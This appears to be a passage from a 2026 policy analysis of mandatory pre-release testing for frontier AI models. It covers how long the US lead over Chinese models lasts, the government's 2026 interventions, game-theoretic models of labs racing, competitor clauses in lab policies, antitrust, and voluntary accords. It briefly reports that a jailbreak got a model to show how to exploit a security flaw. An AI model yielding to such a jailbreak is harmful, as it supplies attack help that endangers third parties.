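| 64 days: Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Raschka | 44% | 47% | More than all of it |
| 93 days: the same model on 3 December, Raschka | 30% | 32% | 97% |
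| Four months: open-weight models in 2026, Epoch AI | 23% | 25% | 74% |
| Eight months: DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, CAISI | 12% | 12% | 37% |

A 30-day test would use up between an eighth and almost half of the public lead. If development continued during testing, this loss would occur only once. If every test halted development, 30-day tests would use up a 93-day lead by the fourth model and an eight-month lead by the ninth. Whether a law halts development therefore matters more in the long run than whether its test takes three weeks or five.

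If models have to queue for testing, release delays could grow from one model to the next. Suppose a government office can examine one model a month, but labs submit two. Each new model then waits longer than the one before, even though no test takes more than a month. Outside testers already complain that they have too little time and money, so a mandate with a fixed deadline would also need enough testers to meet it.

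### What the simple sum leaves out

If testing delays every launch by a month, a lab loses about a month of the extra income its better model would have brought in. It loses this only once, because each model still sells for as long as before its successor replaces it. The lab loses more if customers switch to a rival during the wait and don't come back. A mandate covering all labs that sell in the United States would reduce this risk, since Chinese labs offering their models there would have to wait too. But Americans could still download open weights that a Chinese lab had published elsewhere.

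Investors may also react. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios in June that government control over releases was "hugely bearish", meaning that it could lower the value of AI companies. Labs buy computing power partly with investors' money, so if valuations fell, a rule that delayed releases could delay development too. Kedrosky was making a prediction about markets, and his remark is not evidence that any lab had to cut its research.

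**User feedback.** Users find faults that testers miss, and their requests help a lab decide what to improve. During a test, the lab has to work on its next model without this information. It can get some of the feedback by giving selected customers early access, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.2. A few companies will not use a model in as many ways as the public would, but they may find the most expensive problems.

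A month's delay gives up more progress when models improve faster. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models that do not reason in steps. A month's delay therefore means forgoing about 1.2 points at the faster pace and 0.5 at the slower one. In early 2026, a four-month lag corresponded to 8 points, or 2 points a month.

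The case against delay is strongest if AI begins to do most AI research, because progress would then be faster. But a lab can use a finished model for its own research while testers examine it, so a test before public release would preserve most of this benefit. Some evaluators want models tested before labs may use them internally, which would reduce the danger of an accident inside the lab but delay research more.

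**Help for Chinese labs.** The sum also assumes that a delay in America has no effect on Chinese progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that policymakers should ask how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those China develops itself and those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other means.

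If each month of American delay held Chinese labs back by *g* months, a delay of *d* months would shrink the lead by only (1 − *g*) × *d* months. With *g* = 0.3, an invented value, a month's test would shorten the lead by about three weeks. The real value is uncertain. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that, according to analysts, training on American models is not the only explanation for Chinese labs' progress.

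### The American interventions of June and July 2026

In June 2026, the US government delayed three of the country's most advanced models. The Trump administration had opposed licensing, and it acted without a law requiring testing.

President Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but called off the signing at short notice, saying that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). On 2 June he signed a revised version that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, told clients of the lobbying firm BGR that this was "a minor win for the tech industry".

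The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that the government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". The public could wait longer than 30 days if those partners then have the model to themselves.

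On 12 June the government used export controls, which usually restrict sales of goods and technology abroad, to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models. Froman explains in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the ban also applied inside the United States. It covered some of Anthropic's own employees, according to peteridah in *The State has entered the Model Loop*. Anthropic took both models off the market.

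Steptoe reports that officials acted after someone used a jailbreak to make the model identify security flaws in code and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. The department's AI laboratory tested the model's new safety filter.

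The withdrawal after launch probably disrupted customers more than a test of the same length before launch would have, since some had just begun to use Fable 5. Testing the safeguards before release might also have found the jailbreak while Anthropic could still fix it quietly.

At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* on 29 June that the model was still waiting for approval. By 16 July the evaluator Arena was comparing the model's Sol version with Kimi K3, which suggests that the restriction lasted a few weeks at most. That is about as long as the European guidance allows for testing, but the restriction differed from a testing period because partners could use GPT-5.6 during the wait and OpenAI could learn from them.

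Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, and Axios ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead". Despite the timing, Raschka's figures suggest that the government's interventions in June do not explain why K3 came so close to an American model. If Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned, his 95-day lag means that K3 matched a model that went on sale about 23 April, weeks before the government intervened.

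Raschka's method would also miss much of the effect of a withdrawal. It counts from the day a model first became public, so the 19 days when nobody could buy Fable 5 do not reduce the measured lead. For example, he puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind Fable 5 on 3 December. That count starts around 9 June and includes the 19 days.

The legal and press accounts of the interventions describe delays and reactions but do not measure the American lead before and after. CAISI's May estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Raschka's estimate for Kimi K3, which came out in July, cannot show how the lead changed, because they use different tests and different Chinese models. A useful comparison would apply one set of tests throughout the year and record when each lab finished and released its models.

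The closest thing to an assessment is thezvi's judgement in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. He thought the United States was roughly nine months ahead and that two-month delays would leave it seven, which "still seems like enough". He added that the delays slowed deployment but not OpenAI's work on its next model. Subtracting the delay from the lead is right for a release delay, but nine months is a high starting figure. If the public lead is 93 days, as Raschka has it, a two-month delay would leave about one month.

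Unpredictable delays can also set a lab back by more than their length suggests. A lab that knows it faces a 30-day test can start preparing during post-training and promise customers a later date, but it cannot plan for an order that arrives days after launch. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one critic called the new arrangement "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government had still not published its framework by 13 October, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

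## Whether one rule for all labs would relieve the pressure to rush

If a law required both OpenAI and Google to test their models, OpenAI would no longer have a reason to cut tests for fear of falling behind Google, but it could still fear falling behind DeepSeek. Insiders mostly blame American competitors for rushed tests, so a common rule could relieve more of the pressure than executives' warnings about China suggest.

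### A game between two labs

Suppose two American labs, A and B, finish new models on the same day. Each can test its model for a month or skip the tests and launch at once. Customers' spending is worth 12 points in total (all the numbers are invented), which the labs split evenly, 6 each, if they launch together. If one lab launches a month before the other, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. A lab that skips the tests also loses an average of 2 points to accidents, repairs and bad publicity.

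The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A skips** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B tests, A gets 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. If B skips, A gets 4 by skipping and 2 by testing. Whatever B does, A does better by skipping, and B reasons the same way. So both skip and get 4, although each would have got 6 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither lab is reckless or mistaken about the risk, since each has already counted the 2 points it will lose by skipping.

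Suppose a mandate fines a lab 3 points for skipping tests. If A skips, it now gets 5 when B tests and 1 when B skips, so testing is better for A in both cases. Both labs therefore test, neither pays the fine, and each is 2 points better off than without the mandate, even though the mandate restricts it. Any fine above 2 points is enough if regulators catch every violation. If they catch only half, the fine has to exceed 4 points.

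The mandate matters only when a lab expects to gain more from launching early than it would lose from accidents. If a lab that skipped testing lost 5 points to accidents, both labs would test without a law. The table leaves out harm to the public that causes the lab no loss.

Suppose instead that B is a Chinese lab outside American law. The mandate forces A to test while B keeps skipping the tests, so A's result falls from 4 to 2. The same rule raised A's result by 2 points when B was a domestic rival.

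### Adding a lab that the rule does not bind

American labs face both kinds of rival, so the useful case has three players. A and B are subject to the mandate and a foreign lab, C, is not. If C overtakes them, A and B each get only 1 point. Let *m* be the chance that C overtakes them under the mandate, and *s* the chance if both skip their tests. Each American lab can then expect:

- with the mandate: 6(1 − *m*) + *m* = 6 − 5*m*
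- without it: 4(1 − *s*) + *s* = 4 − 3*s*

The mandate makes the two labs worse off if *m* is greater than 0.4 + 0.6*s*. If C had no chance of overtaking them without the mandate, its chance with the mandate would have to exceed 40%. If C already had a 10% chance, the month of testing would have to raise that to more than 46%.

The threshold falls as being overtaken gets worse:

| Result for A and B if C overtakes them | Threshold if C's chance without the mandate is 0% | Threshold if it is 10% |
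|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 40% | 46% |
| −4 points | 20% | 28% |
| −14 points | 10% | 19% |

The last row might describe an executive who counts a national defeat as a personal loss. Even then, a month of tests would have to raise C's chance from 10% to almost 20%. That is plausible if C is a few weeks behind, but much less so if it is half a year behind.

The calculation covers only the labs' interests and leaves out the wider harms that a government would weigh.

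### Earlier models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a version of this problem in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

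A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, a small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the cut gains the team ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/*n*. The two are equal when:

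s = μ / (en)

If μ is at least as large as *en* (enmity times the number of teams), teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, there is no chance of disaster.

In this version, every team cuts safety by the same amount, so each still wins with probability 1/*n* and gains nothing from the cuts. A rule requiring full safety from everyone would eliminate the disasters without changing any team's chance of winning.

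Under the same assumptions, again with μ = 1 and full enmity, if the rule requires only one of two teams to choose complete safety, the other team does best with a safety level of about 0.82, up from 0.5, because it is likely to win without taking such large risks. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The restricted team's chance of winning falls from a half to a third, but its expected score rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because far fewer races end in disaster.

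That is the opposite of the result in the two-lab game, where the restricted lab lost. In the game, a careless lab's accidents harm only that lab. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, a disaster ruins everyone, so each team benefits when the other has less reason to take risks. An American mandate could therefore help American labs even without China's participation, but only if the main danger is a shared catastrophe and Chinese labs respond by taking more care. The restricted team still wins less often, which matters to readers who care mostly about who wins.

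*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to something in the two-lab game:

- **High trust:** A expects B to test.
- **Shared upside:** both do well if both test.
- **Low exposure:** A loses little if it tests and B skips.
- **Low advantage:** A gains little by skipping while B tests.
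- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both skip.

A fine directly reduces the advantage of skipping safety testing. It also gives A a reason to trust B, because B faces the same fine. The three researchers recommend correcting beliefs that make cooperation harder, such as an unwarranted focus on relative gains. An executive who tells Congress that only the winner of the race matters may strengthen that belief.

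### Newer models

Two works treat the race mainly as a contest between countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma case for racing, arguing that racing makes the opponent more likely to race and that people may overestimate what the winner gains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes two matching sides, but acknowledges that private companies could turn the race into a game with many players.

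That simplification matters a good deal for testing mandates. A model that treats the United States as one player cannot represent OpenAI rushing because of Google. It therefore includes the disadvantage of an American rule, which is that it slows the American player, but leaves out the benefit of ending a dilemma between American labs.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the companies instead. Three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A faster lab is more likely to win the commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have.

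The three competing labs cover this stretch in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule sets a research share for all of them, chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. When one lab slows down alone, the others slow only partway, and the risk falls by much less.

Gan explains that these numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of the commercial contest so that competing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to produce that share, given the other assumptions, but it can't show that rivalry makes real labs hurry. If the race took less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, would make the labs choose that share.

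Gan's common rule is also stricter than a testing mandate, because it limits research. In the model, requiring more safety work achieves much less. Even if every lab had to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. By this reasoning, a testing mandate would stop labs from gaining by skipping tests, but they would still gain by doing everything else faster.

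*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a law requiring it. In the model, each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and that safety knowledge advances at 60% of the firms' top speed. If the firms keep pace with it, their profits grow by 6%. They would both do better by pacing themselves if racing carried a risk of disaster worth more than 4% a year. But preferring this outcome is not enough to bring it about. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

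- When the risk is low, the firms race.
- When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can hold back without a law.

A common rule would be most useful to the firms in the intermediate case, where it could help each trust the other. When risk is low, it would reduce their profits, though it could still benefit the public, whose losses are not included in the model.

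The older and newer models give opposite results on openness. Armstrong and colleagues find that when teams know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% in their two-team example, because a leader that sees a close competitor takes more risks. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before the other notices. The results differ largely because of timing. In the older model, each team chooses its safety level once, so information can only intensify the competition. In the newer one, a firm can watch its rival and respond, which makes cheating less attractive. Labs release several AI models a year and watch one another closely, so the newer assumption seems closer to their situation.

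*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that rivalry itself causes risk-taking. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Unsafe choices built up a personal risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The paper concludes that opponents' behaviour, early habits and fear of falling behind could all lead people to choose the unsafe kind, and that their attitude to risk was only part of the explanation. A simple game played by volunteers is weak evidence of how a company's board would act, but the finding fits the accounts of launches timed to answer Google.

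### The case for leaving domestic rivalry alone

The rivalry that makes American labs rush may also keep them ahead of China. ChatGPT set off an emergency at Google, and Google's Gemini 3 later set off one at OpenAI. Each time, a company that might have grown complacent put more people to work on a better product. Anthropic credits "an exceptionally innovative ecosystem of companies" for the tools behind democracies' lead. A rule that eased this competition could slow American labs while Chinese labs kept their pace.

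The most striking numbers supporting the objection come from Gan's model. Suppose a Chinese lab would finish the race in month 30, a year after competing American labs. If a common rule delayed the American labs until month 69, the Chinese lab would finish more than three years before them.

Competition can also make products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. The competing companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. The result suggests that competition improves safety where customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. It offers less reassurance about the frontier labs, which are in the provider's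 position.

A mandate might also weaken rivalry by making it harder for small companies to compete. In June 2026, Anthropic's Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such rules to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that no cheap generic could reach the market. Karpf, who wants more regulation, also notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

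Applying the rule only to the largest developers or the most capable models would address much of the worry about small companies. The larger objection needs a different answer, which depends on what the labs are competing over.

A lab can compete by building a better model or by launching sooner after it has finished one. A testing mandate mainly restricts the second. Suppose lab A finishes a model on 1 March and lab B finishes an equally good one on 15 March. If both must test for 28 days, A launches on 29 March and B on 12 April, so A keeps the two-week lead it gained by working faster. Without the rule, B could skip its tests and launch on 15 March, two weeks before A if A still ran its own. The mandate thus protects the competition that improves American AI and removes the reward for skipping tests, which doesn't improve it. OpenAI won attention by presenting GPT-4o a day before Google's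 conference, but the model would have been just as good a week later.

The distinction isn't absolute. An earlier launch brings in revenue that helps pay for the next model and feedback that helps improve it. Labs would also still feel some of the old pressure, but earlier in development. To upstage a conference in May, a lab would have to finish its model in April, and it might rush post-training to do so. It might also choose the quickest tests that satisfied the law. A mandate that specified only a number of days would do little to prevent that, so the law would also need to set standards for the tests or require independent testers.

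One rule for all labs works for testing but not for limits on research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles, including one on testing and auditing and another on "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Speed limits deliberately restrain competition on ability, so anyone who proposes them has to explain what would stop a Chinese lab from catching up.

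*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a coordinated slowdown could give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". Amodei combines the slowdown with export controls on chips. In an earlier statement, he said that the real risk to American leadership was selling China chips it couldn't make itself, not a single state law that applied only to the largest companies. If he is right, Washington could offset some of the competitive disadvantage of a domestic rule by tightening chip export controls on China.

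### Chinese models sold in the United States

Like the EU's AI Act, an American law could apply to every model offered in the country. A Chinese company would then have to test its model before selling access to it through an app or website, or lose American customers.

Open-weight models are harder to cover, because a developer in Beijing can publish the weights without doing any business in the United States. Congress could put the duty on the American companies that host the model for others, since courts can reach their staff and assets. These companies also have the weights, so they could hire testers to retrain the model and look for hidden abilities without the developer's help. The law could let hosts share one set of results so that they don't each have to repeat the same work.

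Such a rule would not apply to someone who downloaded a model's weights and ran them privately. It also would not stop a hacker from removing the safeguards of a model that had passed its safety tests.

In the three-player game, the rule would keep C from taking A's and B's American customers during the month of tests. That would remove part of the commercial pressure that Chinese models put on American labs, though customers elsewhere, such as a bank in Brazil, could still use C's untested model immediately. The rule would do nothing about the race between countries, since Chinese companies and the Chinese army could also use the model immediately.

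### Competitor clauses in the labs' own policies

Labs have partly anticipated this problem in their voluntary safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

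Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar footnote. If another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, because doing so would add little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

Both clauses amount to a promise to be careful unless someone else isn't. Such a promise can encourage restraint, since Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of racing later can give firms a reason to hold back now. But it can also spread carelessness, because one lab's lapse lets the next one relax, and each lab that follows can truthfully say it did not start the decline.

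Neither clause distinguishes American competitors from Chinese ones. A mandate would stop an American lab from triggering the clauses by skipping required tests, but a Chinese lab still could. If the law also set a minimum that no company could waive, American labs would have to keep testing regardless of what a Chinese lab did. A supporter of the race-based argument would object to that minimum, which the voluntary policies do not include.

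### Antitrust law and joint restraint

The labs could escape the two-lab dilemma by agreeing to test, but American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. An agreement to test can resemble price-fixing, because both benefit the companies by ending one form of competition between them. Price-fixing harms customers, whereas an agreement to test might help them, though they would also wait longer for new models.

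In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't think it had to wait for an exemption before beginning.

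On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Huamani, they argue that the agreement took shape largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his proposal and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. They say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

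The evidence Huamani describes is mainly public statements. Rivals can support the same idea in public without promising one another anything, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. But even a weak case can make company lawyers wary of a meeting about how long to test the next model.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. A testing mandate would avoid their complaint because each lab would be obeying a law, not making an agreement with its competitors. Antitrust law therefore makes a public rule more useful to the labs than it would be if they could simply sign a contract with each other.

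### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei said it was only a start, while David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

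The Accord covers the right companies for the two-lab game, since it includes all the American competitors that insiders have named. But Gan points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast labs develop. Without a fine, a lab that shortens its tests still gets 8 points while a careful rival gets 2. Publishing the auditors' findings could serve as a penalty, but only if the damage to a lab's reputation outweighed the benefit of launching first.

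France's Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives an earlier list of six governments and ten companies, and says others could still join.

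Developers who signed the Paris Call promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, even during training. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A lab could reasonably claim that giving outside testers a few days of access already meets that standard. The text sets no minimum testing time and no penalty. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the call lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

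The signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This commitment could become stronger if the US government adopted a testing standard, because both labs would already have promised to follow it.

Neither list includes the United States, China, any Chinese lab or Google. Google is the competitor that insiders connected with the launch dates of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Even if OpenAI kept every promise in the Paris Call, the document would give it no assurance that Google was testing for as long.
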